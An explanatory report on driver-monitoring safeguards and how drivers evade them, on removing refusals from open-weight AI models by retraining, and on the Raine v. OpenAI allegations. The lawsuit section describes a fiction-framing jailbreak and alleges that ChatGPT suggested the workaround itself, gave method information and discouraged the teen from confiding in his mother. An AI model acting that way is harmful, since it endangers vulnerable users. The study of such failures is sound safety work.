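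Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, followed 29 other drivers who each had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. They used video to record when drivers handled a phone or another object, or took both hands off the wheel, rather than counting warnings. In the second half of the month, drivers were more likely to do these things with Volvo's partial automation on than when driving manually.

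The drivers fell into three groups, because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the research. With the automation on, drivers in the first two groups were more distracted in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group was distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to IIHS.

This third group was also the only one with the newer warnings, in which the symbol turned red and the tones became more urgent. Because the group had only nine members and different training, which stressed the system's benefits, the result doesn't show that stronger warnings make people less attentive. But it also doesn't support the idea that stronger warnings are enough to keep them attentive.

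In earlier research from the same programme, once drivers had used the Volvo system for a month, their likelihood of letting go of the wheel completely was over 12 times what it was in manual driving, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. But that increase was from a very low base. In the 2024 study, no group had both hands off the wheel for more than 0.7% of its recorded highway driving, including manual driving. The increase in time spent on phones and other objects is more worrying.

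### 150 prompts in Texas

In the most extreme known case of a driver keeping up with the alerts, a man using Autopilot in a 2019 Model X hit a police vehicle at 54 mph in Montgomery County, Texas, on 27 February 2021. The police vehicle was stopped in a traffic lane with its lights flashing. The crash injured five officers and the driver they had pulled over. The Wall Street Journal obtained the Tesla's video and data and found that the car had prompted him to take control about 150 times in 34 minutes, according to Autoblog's *Tesla driver plowed into police car despite 150 warnings from Autopilot* (2023).

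That is about one prompt every 14 seconds. At highway speed, it is about one every quarter of a mile, more than ten times the rate in the IIHS study. Autopilot was still on at the end, so he had presumably answered nearly all of them in time. Autobody News' *Tesla Driver Who Crashed into Police Car Warned by Autopilot 150 Times* reports that the car had no cabin camera. A torque sensor can't distinguish a drunk driver's tug on the wheel from a sober driver's.

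The officers sued Tesla. The company said the driver, who was allegedly impaired, was responsible (both sides are in Jalopnik's *Tesla Alerted Driver 150 Times To Take The Wheel*). If he was drunk, he bears much of the blame. But the pattern of prompts was a strong sign that something was wrong, and Autopilot handled the last prompt much like the first.

A driver can also satisfy a torque sensor with very little effort. The fatal Williston crash led the NTSB to criticise wheel torque as a measure of attention. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

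### Evasion or compliance?

One view is that drivers who respond to every alert are complying with the monitor, and that the fault lies with whoever wrote its rule. Drivers learn that rule mostly from the alerts, so when a glance or a nudge of the wheel satisfies the monitor, they learn that it is enough. False alarms support this view, since a driver who nudges the wheel with a hand already on it is responding honestly to a mistaken alert.

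A driver who looks up only to stop the chime, then goes back to a film, is arguably evading the monitor. The driver knows what the chime is for, and Ford's manual separately says that drivers must keep their eyes on the road at all times.

Intent separates evasion from other misuse, and the records rarely show it. The San Antonio driver's glances were real, and nothing suggests that he knew how the timer worked, so he probably misused the system without trying to evade the monitor. The NTSB suspects that the Philadelphia driver held her phone where she did to avoid alerts. An alert 26 seconds earlier would have given her a reason to move it, but people also hold phones up because it is comfortable, and the board could not interview her. The Texas driver may have been too drunk to plan much.

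Courts may need to settle the question to assign blame, but designers don't, because the same change would catch both kinds of driver. If a monitor penalises only unanswered alerts, drivers can avoid the penalty by answering quickly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that penalties could also depend on how often alerts have come during a trip, how far they escalated and what the driver did afterwards. Tesla's recall moved in this direction by counting frequent warnings towards a suspension. Such a rule could have suspended the Texas driver's access long before his 150th prompt.

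A rule that penalizes drivers by counting alerts is only as fair as those alerts are accurate. Counting the early reminders in the IIHS study would have punished many people who were following the instructions. Carmakers can rely more on camera alerts, provided the software doesn't treat every look at a mirror as a lapse.

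## Software whose safeguards the owner can change: openpilot and open-weight models

Drivers who used weights and plastic heads fooled the monitor's sensors without changing its software. An owner of openpilot, a driving program whose code is public, can edit the monitor's software directly. Open-weight AI models raise the same problem because anyone can download and retrain their internal parameters (weights). A monitor that its user can edit may still catch unintentional lapses, but it does little to stop someone who wants to remove it.

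### comma.ai and its device

George Hotz, known for unlocking the first iPhone, founded comma.ai in 2015. Its current device, the $999 comma four, has its own cameras and computer, mounts on the windscreen and connects to the car's electronics. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) explains that openpilot steers through the car's existing motors and controllers. On some of the 300 or more supported models, openpilot also controls speed, while on others the factory cruise control does.

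Comma.ai published openpilot's code after a dispute with NHTSA. In October 2016 the agency demanded information about the company's first product and warned that it could prohibit its sale. The company abandoned the product the next day, as Fortune (2016) reported, and released the code about a month later. Withdrawing code that people have already copied is much harder for a regulator than blocking a product.

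### The monitor and the limits on steering

openpilot has a camera monitor that alerts distracted or sleeping drivers. comma.ai gave its reasons for having one in *Safety and Driver Attention*, an early blog post. At that stage openpilot made several minor mistakes per drive, so nobody would confuse it with a superhuman driver, but the company expected that to change once mistakes came hours apart. It now advertises software that can drive for hours without intervention. By its own reasoning, the monitor matters much more than it did then.

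The company's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post written for older hardware, sets out three principles. The driver must always pay attention, always be able to take back control immediately, and have time to react to any change in the car's path. A small separate processor helps enforce the last two. It stops passing on commands when the driver brakes, and it limits how sharply the software can steer. The carmaker's controllers add protection. Owners can therefore experiment with the driving model without much risk that a bad version will jerk the wheel.

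These limits assume an attentive driver. comma.ai's *Safety* documentation implies that openpilot, steering as hard as the limits allow, needs 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. A car centred in an American highway lane has about a metre of room on each side, so the driver has roughly a second to react before it crosses the line. Drivers in the IIHS study took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel after a reminder. Drivers would probably react faster to a swerve than to a reminder, but someone looking at a phone might still not react in time.

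The post also argues that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option", since the driver must never rely on the car to act. But when a car is closing on a stopped truck at 70 mph, doing nothing is safe only if the driver is watching, and no limit on steering can ensure that.

### Rules for modified versions

comma.ai permits forks, or modified copies, of openpilot but tells their makers not to disable or weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and acceleration. Anyone who changes the code for the steering and acceleration checks must keep the full set of safety tests, pass all of them and stop using the openpilot trademark. The rules include no comparable test for the monitoring, so someone has to judge whether a change has weakened it.

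comma.ai's penalty is to ban the fork's maker and users from its servers. Some fork makers have adopted the rule as their own. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* applies it to all official versions of that fork and threatens violators with a ban from both projects' channels. An older notice for a different fork tells users that comma.ai has listed it as unsafe, probably in part because of changes to the monitoring code, and will ban their devices if they upload data. It adds that accidents are the user's own responsibility.

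The ban is a mild penalty because openpilot runs on the device in the car. A banned owner loses online services but can still drive with it. Owners can also turn off data collection, which leaves comma.ai little chance of noticing a forbidden change. By default the device doesn't save video of the driver, which is good for privacy but removes another way to check. The rules probably have the most influence on fork makers who want comma.ai's approval, and do very little to stop an owner determined to drive without a monitor.

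comma.ai could make the monitor harder to remove. The separate processor could refuse to pass on steering commands unless they came with a signal from monitoring software that the company had digitally signed. Owners could still change the rest. But comma.ai would have to lock the processor as well, giving up some of the openness that attracts its customers, and a signed monitor could still mistake a plastic head for a driver.

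### NHTSA's investigation

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26007) of openpilot and the last three generations of comma.ai's hardware, about 30,000 devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five crashes involved stopped or slow-moving vehicles in the car's own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of them injured 11 others. NHTSA has confirmed that in "multiple crashes" the system was on or engaged, and its early view is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the other vehicles. A device can be on without controlling the car, so the agency still has to establish what openpilot was doing in each crash.

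Lambert found four of the five crashes in NHTSA's public data. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an emergency vehicle stopped on a highway in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. comma.ai told NHTSA that the device appeared to be running third-party software. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) connects this to a crash that Louisiana's state police had described, in which a Toyota hit an empty police car that had its lights flashing, and two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died. In July 2026, a Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car near Mona, Utah, at about 56 mph.

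The crash most relevant to driver monitoring happened in Missouri in September 2025, when a Honda Accord hit the vehicle ahead at about 82 mph, causing serious injuries. Honda, citing a police report and court documents, said the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep.

No published account alleges that anyone altered or disabled the driver monitoring in any of the five crashes. NHTSA has said that some of the crashes, including at least one fatal one, may involve modified software, and *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026) reports that the agency wants to know whether drivers were running forks. But a fork may change only the display or the driving model and leave the driver monitoring unchanged.

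The Missouri crash raises questions about the driver monitoring even if nobody had modified it. 汽车商业评论 points out that if the driver was asleep, investigators need to know whether the monitoring was on, whether it detected the problem and what the system did when the driver failed to respond. On a car where openpilot controls only the steering, it may be able to do little more than sound a warning or stop steering, which is also dangerous at 82 mph with the driver asleep.

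comma.ai had warned customers about this kind of hazard. Its *Limitations* page says that openpilot's lane centring may not steer around stopped or slow-moving vehicles. But warnings in Tesla's manual did not persuade NHTSA that drivers alone were to blame for Autopilot crashes. The agency also quotes comma.ai's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have", which may prompt the same objection that it made to the name "Autopilot". According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026), the evaluation will cover the safeguards as well as the system's performance.

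Five crashes don't establish how risky openpilot is. comma.ai claims more than 400 million miles of use, which works out to one of these crashes per 80 million miles, but that rate includes only crashes NHTSA learned of. Open code also makes each crash harder to reconstruct, because investigators have to find out which version was running and what its maker had changed. comma.ai could say only what the Louisiana device "appears" to have been running.

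### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an AI model

comma.ai can at least ban a device from its servers. The maker of an open-weight model has even less control, because people can run their copies without ever contacting the company, and it can't recall them. Classifiers that guard a hosted chatbot don't come with the download. Retraining can also remove a model's trained refusals, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model in the first place. A safeguard for such a model has to be in the weights and has to survive retraining.

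O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that safeguards added after a model's main training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. The researchers instead kept dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model would not have that knowledge to withhold.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data for others. To save computing, the full filter first searched for suspicious terms, which quickly cleared most documents, and then used a classifier to examine the rest. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

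The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in a biological attack. The team saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests. It then attacked its own models by retraining them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models with the existing safeguards.

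Those 300 million tokens equaled only about 0.05% of the models' training text, so the result doesn't show that a richer attacker would fail. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for the ability to do harm, but someone who can answer them may still lack laboratory skills. The most important limitation O'Brien and colleagues report is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most when the missing information is hard to find elsewhere, and the team recommends it as one of several safeguards.

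Other experiments also support filtering, though the size of the effect varies. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's margin over random guessing on questions about such weapons fell by about a third, which is useful but leaves much of the knowledge in place.

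Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering worked better in larger models, which is encouraging because one might expect a more capable model to work out what its developers had left out. But all the models were small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for frontier models.

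Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it tested what would happen if somebody removed the safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. It makes sense to assume the safeguards will be removed, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The result applies only to gpt-oss, so each more capable release needs its own test.

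### A removable check and a missing capability

Training a model to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing. If the developer filtered that knowledge out of the training data, the attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it. Filtering therefore makes the first alteration harder, but once one person has shared the altered model, others can use it without repeating that work, just as they can use a model with its refusals removed.

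Removing dangerous material from training data also makes a model less useful to legitimate users. A company that hosts a model can give a vaccine researcher answers that it refuses to others, but a model that never learned the material can't help the researcher or anyone else unless they supply it. Some dangerous abilities also don't come from a distinct set of documents that developers could remove. Developers can remove documents about dangerous pathogens and keep most of biology, but a model that writes and repairs software well will have much of what it needs to attack software.

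An openpilot owner can edit the driver-monitoring code, but the car's own controllers still limit how much steering force openpilot can apply. Designers can't guarantee a driver's attention in the same way. They could make the automation less capable so that drivers have to stay involved, but customers buy openpilot because it leaves them less to do.

### Open code on public roads

Open software has safety advantages. The NTSB found the flaw in Ford's five-second timer only after people had died, whereas anyone can read openpilot's driver-warning rules without waiting for a crash. Owners can improve a car that its manufacturer no longer updates. Researchers also benefit, since outsiders could hardly have run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on a company's closed model. Some owners just want control. Landymore (2026) reports in Futurism that a man who posted a video in September 2026 of his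 Tesla driving with sunnypilot was pleased to be "no longer renting a closed system".

The writer Cairo Smith replied that people shouldn't be free to run any software they like on a self-driving car. Smith has a point, because the owner isn't the only one at risk. Passengers and other drivers usually don't know which version of the software a car is running, and can't consent to it.

For cars, a compromise looks possible. comma.ai could keep the monitor's code public but prevent owners from running an altered monitor on the road. Outsiders could still inspect the code and report flaws, and researchers could test changes on closed tracks, but owners could no longer repair that one part themselves. Open-weight models don't allow the same compromise, because anyone who can inspect the weights can also retrain them.

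## What test bodies and lawmakers require of driver monitors

Few drivers can edit their car's monitoring software, so how easily they can defeat it depends mostly on what the carmaker installed. Carmakers design monitors partly to satisfy the organisations that rate cars and the authorities that approve them. Most official tests check whether a monitor notices inattentive drivers who aren't trying to hide their inattention. IIHS also tries to fool the monitor, but neither IIHS nor the main European tests use a false face.

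### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes tests in seven categories, including driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures. To earn the top mark in driver monitoring, a system must give an alert within 15 seconds whenever the driver's eyes drop, the whole head drops, or the hands are off the wheel and busy with something else. Testers run most tests three times, and IIHS counts the worst result.

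Some of the tests imitate drivers' attempts to evade monitoring. Testers cover the camera and, separately, the driver's face. They also put a weight on the steering wheel while the driver holds a phone-sized foam block, to see whether the car can detect someone "trying to fool the system". If the weight makes the automation switch off, they adjust the weight and try again.

If the camera is covered, the automation must either not start or give an alert within five seconds of starting. If someone covers the camera during the drive, the car must give an alert within ten seconds. A system that fails either test gets no credit for tracking the eyes or head.

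IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates one of 14 systems, Lexus Teammate, as acceptable, two as marginal and 11 as poor. None passed every monitoring test. Ford's two systems came closest. They gave an alert immediately when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, but didn't detect that the driver's hands were busy. BMW's system didn't respond to a covered camera, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver camera.

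IIHS did not list the results of the weight test separately, but the category scores in its *Partial automation safeguards* imply some of them. BMW and Mercedes-Benz each got credit for monitoring one of the driver's eyes, head or hands. Neither could have earned that credit for eyes or head, so both must have earned it for hands, which requires passing the weight test. At least two systems on sale at the time could therefore detect that the driver's hands were off a weighted wheel, and Mercedes-Benz's did so without a camera.

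IIHS's overall rating is an unreliable guide to how hard a driver monitor is to fool. IIHS adds up penalty points across the categories and rates a system "poor" if it gets 50 or more. Ford BlueCruise got only 5 points for driver monitoring, but it was rated poor overall because it got 50 in the category that covers seat belts, emergency braking and lane departure prevention. GM's Super Cruise got 30 for driver monitoring, the worst possible score, but its total of 46 earned it the better rating of "marginal".

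The tests also don't check how a monitor handles brief glances up. The test driver looks down and keeps looking down, so a monitor that resets its timer whenever the driver glances up can still pass. Nine days after the Philadelphia crash, IIHS rated BlueCruise's attention reminders good, while the system still had the resetting timer that the NTSB later criticised.

If a driver doesn't respond to louder alerts, IIHS expects the car to start slowing down within 35 seconds, call for help, and keep the driver from restarting the automation for the rest of the drive. Only GM's system did all three. Lexus Teammate started its alerts after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Three other systems took no emergency action.

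The ratings are also getting old. In January 2026 the IIHS list still contained only the original 14 systems, and IIHS announced no new round between May and October. Its Tesla results come from software that predates the December 2023 recall, so they are of little use for judging a Tesla on sale today.

### Euro NCAP's 2026 tests

Euro NCAP can't ban cars, but carmakers want its five-star rating. Drowsiness and distraction alerts used to be worth two points in that rating, and driver monitoring is worth 25 from 2026, according to Auto Express.

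Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) divides these points among several kinds of inattention. A monitor should detect a single look away from the road lasting three to four seconds, as well as shorter looks that add up. It has to detect both "owl" movements, in which the driver turns their head, and "lizard" movements, in which the driver moves mostly their eyes.

Euro NCAP also awards five points for detecting phone use. The harder tests include a phone held up against the view through the windscreen, but they exclude the central area. A car could therefore get full marks for phone detection and still mistake a look at a phone for a look at the road, as Ford's monitor did.

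If a driver doesn't look back at the road within three seconds of a warning, or keeps their eyes closed for six seconds, the monitor may classify them as unresponsive. The car should then slow to below 10 km/h or stop, while staying in its lane or moving somewhere safer. This response is worth two of the 25 points.

The carmaker supplies a file of evidence, and the laboratory then tests only a sample. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver wears a randomly chosen cap, hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. If dark sunglasses stop the monitor from working, the car must notify the driver within ten seconds. Honest drivers wear all of these, so the tests measure reliability more than resistance to cheating.

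Euro NCAP grades partial automation separately. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives a car up to 100 points for how much the system helps and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged, then uses the lower score:

assistance competence = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement)

A car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60 overall, and more capable automation wouldn't raise that score. NHTSA had objected to the same imbalance between assistance and engagement in Autopilot. But monitoring accounts for only 25 of the 100 engagement points, so a car could lose all 25 and still score 75 for engagement.

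Systems that detect hands only through steering-wheel torque get no points for hand detection. To get any points for detecting distraction, the car must switch the assistance off within ten seconds of the camera becoming fully blocked, and must not let the driver turn it on again until the camera's view is clear. A carmaker that gets less than half marks for monitoring in this grading also loses all 25 monitoring points in the star rating, which is a much stronger reason to fit a good camera than the grade alone.

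Euro NCAP also offers four bonus points if the system locks the driver out for the rest of the journey after about three distractions within 30 minutes. But it caps the distraction score at 20 points, which a system can reach without a lockout, so the carmakers with the best detection gain no extra points by adding one.

### The EU distraction-warning rule

The EU requires distraction warnings, including in cars that can't steer themselves. The rule has applied to new vehicle types since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law.

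The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) set out the technical requirements. The monitor must warn a driver whose gaze stays away from the windows and roughly more than 30° below eye level for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h.

The EU rule would not have caught either driver in the last five seconds before the two fatal BlueCruise crashes. The San Antonio driver's longest look at the screen in that time was 1.6 seconds, and the Philadelphia driver apparently held her phone in front of the windscreen, which the rule doesn't treat as looking down. The EU forbids carmakers from resetting the timer when a driver looks up very briefly, but carmakers choose the minimum duration and can set it as low as 0.05 seconds. Ford's timer reset after a look of 0.2 seconds, so a similar timer could meet the EU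 requirement.

If the driver ignores the warning, the car may make it more intense, but it doesn't have to slow down or lock anything. A driver who finds the warning annoying can legally turn it off without a defeat device, though it comes back on the next time the car starts.

The EU requires a warning light when the camera is blocked. The car has to recognise a lasting obstruction, at least when the sensor receives no light. A plastic head wouldn't trigger that minimum check, because the camera would still receive plenty of light and have a face in view. Carmakers must also protect the failure warning against simple modification or provide another way to check the system. Inspectors must be able to verify the software's integrity if the car's technology allows it.

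The approval test is much easier to pass than the IIHS test. A test driver, normally without glasses, a hat or a beard, looks at up to 14 places in the cabin at each of two speeds. If the monitor misses a look, it gets two more chances, and it fails only if it misses all three. If a monitor misses each look with probability m, independently of the others, its chance of passing at one place and speed is 1 − m³. Its chance of passing an IIHS test that counts the worst of three trials is (1 − m)³.

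A monitor that misses one in five looks away from the road would pass the EU test for a given place and speed 99% of the time, and would pass all 28 combinations about 80% of the time. It would pass a single IIHS test only 51% of the time. These figures assume that misses are independent, but in practice a monitor that can't detect a driver looking at the gear shifter will probably miss it every time. The EU reasonably allows retests because the human driver may make a mistake, but retests also make it easier for an unreliable monitor to pass. Carmakers must also supply evidence from their own repeated tests.

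### International rules for partial automation

The EU warning is allowed to switch off while partial automation is running, provided the automation has "an appropriate driver monitoring system" of its own. Carmakers must then turn to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers the approval of "driver control assistance systems", including partial automation. The regulation comes from UNECE, the UN body that writes vehicle regulations for Europe and many other countries, and came into force on 22 September 2024.

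In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed changes that would allow hands-off driving on motorways and let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council criticises this as a step towards "Level 2++" in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026). According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed the proposal's stronger monitoring provisions but objected that the changes might make driver assistance too much like automated driving.

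Norway's objection is serious. With hands-off driving, someone who uses a plastic head to fool the camera no longer has to fool the steering wheel sensor too, so the camera would have to be much harder to fool. The changes also conflict with the IIHS ratings, which penalise any system that changes lanes without the driver starting or confirming the move. GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's FSD lost points for this in 2024.

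Countries voted 35 to 0 in March 2026 for a new UN regulation on driver distraction warnings, No. 183, which is based on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, its term for partial automation, and proposed that the standard take effect in 2027.

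### The gap in US law

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring in partly automated cars. NHTSA can investigate a system and press for a recall, as it did with Autopilot, but it usually does so only after crashes expose a problem. California bans devices that defeat driver monitors but doesn't specify how well a monitor must resist them. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require better monitors.

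Several bills before a House subcommittee in January 2026 would have left this gap open. Brooks (2026), who directs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the subcommittee that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would adopt the SAE levels into federal law but regulate only Level 3 and above. He said this would "federalize the Level 2 Loophole" that has let companies such as Tesla sell partial automation without adequate safeguards. He made a similar complaint about the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act. A third bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would write NHTSA's crash-reporting order into law and extend it to incidents without a crash. This would give the agency better evidence about monitors but wouldn't set a standard for them.

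Brooks also argued that Level 2 systems have been implicated in more US deaths and injuries over the past decade than all higher levels combined. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because far more people drive Level 2 cars. His better argument is that a Level 2 driver, like a Level 3 driver, may have to take over within seconds. It would be odd to regulate only the higher-level cars, since they require less of the driver.

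### The main requirements compared

| Scheme | Signal | If the camera is blocked | Evasion test | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS rating | Eyes, head and hands | Refuse to start, or give an alert | Weight on the wheel, covered camera, covered face | Rest of the drive, for the top mark |
| Euro NCAP assisted-driving grade | Gaze, plus hands by more than torque | Switch off within 10 seconds | None with a defeat device or false face | Rest of the journey, for bonus points |
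| Euro NCAP star rating | Gaze and eye closure | Tell the driver within 10 seconds | None, but testers wear hats, masks and sunglasses | None |
| EU distraction rule | Gaze | Show a failure warning | None | None |
| US federal law | No standard | No standard | No standard | No standard |

The first three rows in the table list conditions for earning points, so a carmaker can ignore them and accept a worse score. The EU rule is the only compulsory one listed, and it requires the least.

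### Objections to the rules

Drivers' most common complaint is false alarms. CompleteCar's *Euro NCAP to change how it rates electronic safety aids* says carmakers have met recent safety rules bluntly, and that surveys show large numbers of drivers switching the warnings off. The EU tells carmakers to minimise false alarms but sets no maximum rate. Euro NCAP goes further. Its test drivers note irrelevant warnings on public roads, and it can withhold points if the problem is serious. This should catch the worst monitors, but one that gives a false alarm every three hours could easily give none during a short test drive.

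Euro NCAP also rewards cars that respond to distraction without annoying the driver. When the monitor classifies the driver as distracted, the car can give its collision warning or brake at least a fifth of a second earlier, which is about 20 feet at 70 mph. A carmaker that does this may let drivers silence further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once they have acknowledged the first. Drivers then have less reason to fool the camera, and those who still do lose the earlier warning or braking.

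Cameras cost money, and the EU rule affects cheap cars as well as expensive ones. IIHS partly answered this objection by pointing out that some fixes need only a software update. An update can fix a badly designed timer, but it can't add a camera. Brooks argues that without regulation, carmakers tend to sell safety features as paid extras, which leaves everyone on the road at risk from drivers who didn't buy them.

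EU rules give drivers fairly strong privacy protection. Distraction monitors may use a camera but may not identify the driver, and they must work within a closed system that keeps only the data they need. This limits what the monitors can do about evasion, because a carmaker that wanted to check the driver's identity would have to do it outside the distraction-warning system.

A rule can also tie carmakers to one technique. The EU specifies where the driver may look and for how long, so a company with a better way to measure attention still has to build a gaze monitor. The company may add other warnings, including one for a driver whose mind has wandered, but it earns no credit for them in the required test. Euro NCAP is more flexible and accepts alternative ways of detecting repeated glances. Both still use gaze as the main proxy for attention, although some drivers in the test-track experiment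 hit an object they were looking straight at.

Carmakers can exploit a fixed test much as drivers exploit a fixed monitor, by meeting the rule without serving its purpose. A Euro NCAP representative told Auto Express that there is a formula for earning five stars, that "everyone knows how to do it", and that the organisation would start varying its test scenarios. It already chooses gaze locations and accessories at random. Adding a false face to those accessories would be an easy way to find out which cameras can be fooled, and carmakers would have to prepare for it even if most cars were never tested with one.

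## Two consumer chatbot cases: self-harm safeguards and image limits

Car monitors face standard tests, but much of what the public knows about how chatbot safeguards fail comes from lawsuits and journalists' experiments. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a family blames ChatGPT for a teenager's death, and OpenAI replies that he misused it. Reporters tested the limits that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put on its chatbot Grok after users had it undress people in photographs. In both cases, it matters whether users got past a working safeguard or the safeguards were weak or missing to begin with.

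### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Their filing, *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), argues that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users of the danger. No court has ruled on whether the family's account is true.

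According to the complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within a few months he was telling it about suicidal thoughts, and by March 2025 about suicide attempts. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, typically replied with sympathy and a suggestion to seek help, sometimes with crisis resources, but it never ended a conversation. It often gave him information when he asked about methods, and it discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

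The family contrasts this with how ChatGPT handles copyright. ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a whole book still in copyright, and it refused when Adam asked for a picture of a famous person. The comparison is only partly fair. Refusing to recite a book puts nobody in danger, but a suicidal teenager who is cut off may lose a prompt to contact a crisis line (in the US, anyone can call or text 988). Still, ChatGPT could have refused to discuss methods and kept talking to Adam about everything else.

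### The claim to be writing fiction

The complaint describes one exchange in March 2025 that looks like a jailbreak. ChatGPT first resisted a question about methods and gave crisis resources, then answered after Adam said he was working on a character. But the family alleges that ChatGPT had suggested this workaround shortly before, when it offered to help if his question was for a piece of writing. In the same message, it acknowledged that he might be asking for personal reasons.

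Users who falsely claim to be writing fiction misrepresent why they are asking. This is hard to check from a single message, because some novelists do ask chatbots for help writing about suicide. But if the complaint is accurate, Adam had already described his own suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT at length, and anyone who had read those messages would have doubted his claim to be asking about a character.

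The fictional framing can't explain everything the family alleges. In the final conversation, as quoted in the complaint, Adam did not claim to be writing anything. ChatGPT's reply indicated that his purpose was clear, yet it still answered his question. If the quotation is fair, the safeguards failed even though he had told the chatbot the truth.

### What the internal flags recorded

OpenAI's moderation software scores messages and images for content such as self-harm, violence and sex. The complaint gives these figures for Adam's conversations:

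| What the complaint reports | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Of these, scored above 50% confidence | 181 |
| Of these, scored above 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 |
| Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 1,275 |

According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded his age. The last photograph he uploaded, which the family says showed his preparations, got a self-harm score of 0%.

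The family's lawyers wrote the complaint before OpenAI had to hand over internal records. They present the scores as ones OpenAI's systems produced in real time, but OpenAI also offers its moderation software to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run some of the chats through it afterwards. If the scores existed at the time, OpenAI had a warning and did nothing with it. Otherwise, it had a tool that would have given a warning but may not have been using it to flag these chats.

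ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide don't show how often it said something harmful, because a reply that names a suicide hotline would presumably count as a mention.

### Why a monitor can miss a pattern

Only 23 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 90%. A monitor that intervened only at that level would have let 94% of them through. Lowering the threshold to 50% would catch many more, but it would also flag more students writing about *Romeo and Juliet* and more people grieving for a friend. A monitor that judges each message separately cannot avoid this tradeoff, because many individual messages are ambiguous.

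Adding up the evidence works better. Suppose that a certain kind of bleak message is three times as likely to come from someone in danger as from someone who isn't. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week, which can serve as the starting probability. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, then after n of them the odds that the user is in danger are

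odds = (0.0015 / 0.9985) × 3^n

| Messages of this kind | Probability that the user is in danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 6 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

A monitor that looked at each message alone would assign each a probability of 0.45% and never act. One that kept a running total would reach 50% at the sixth message. Ford's resetting timer had much the same flaw as the first monitor.

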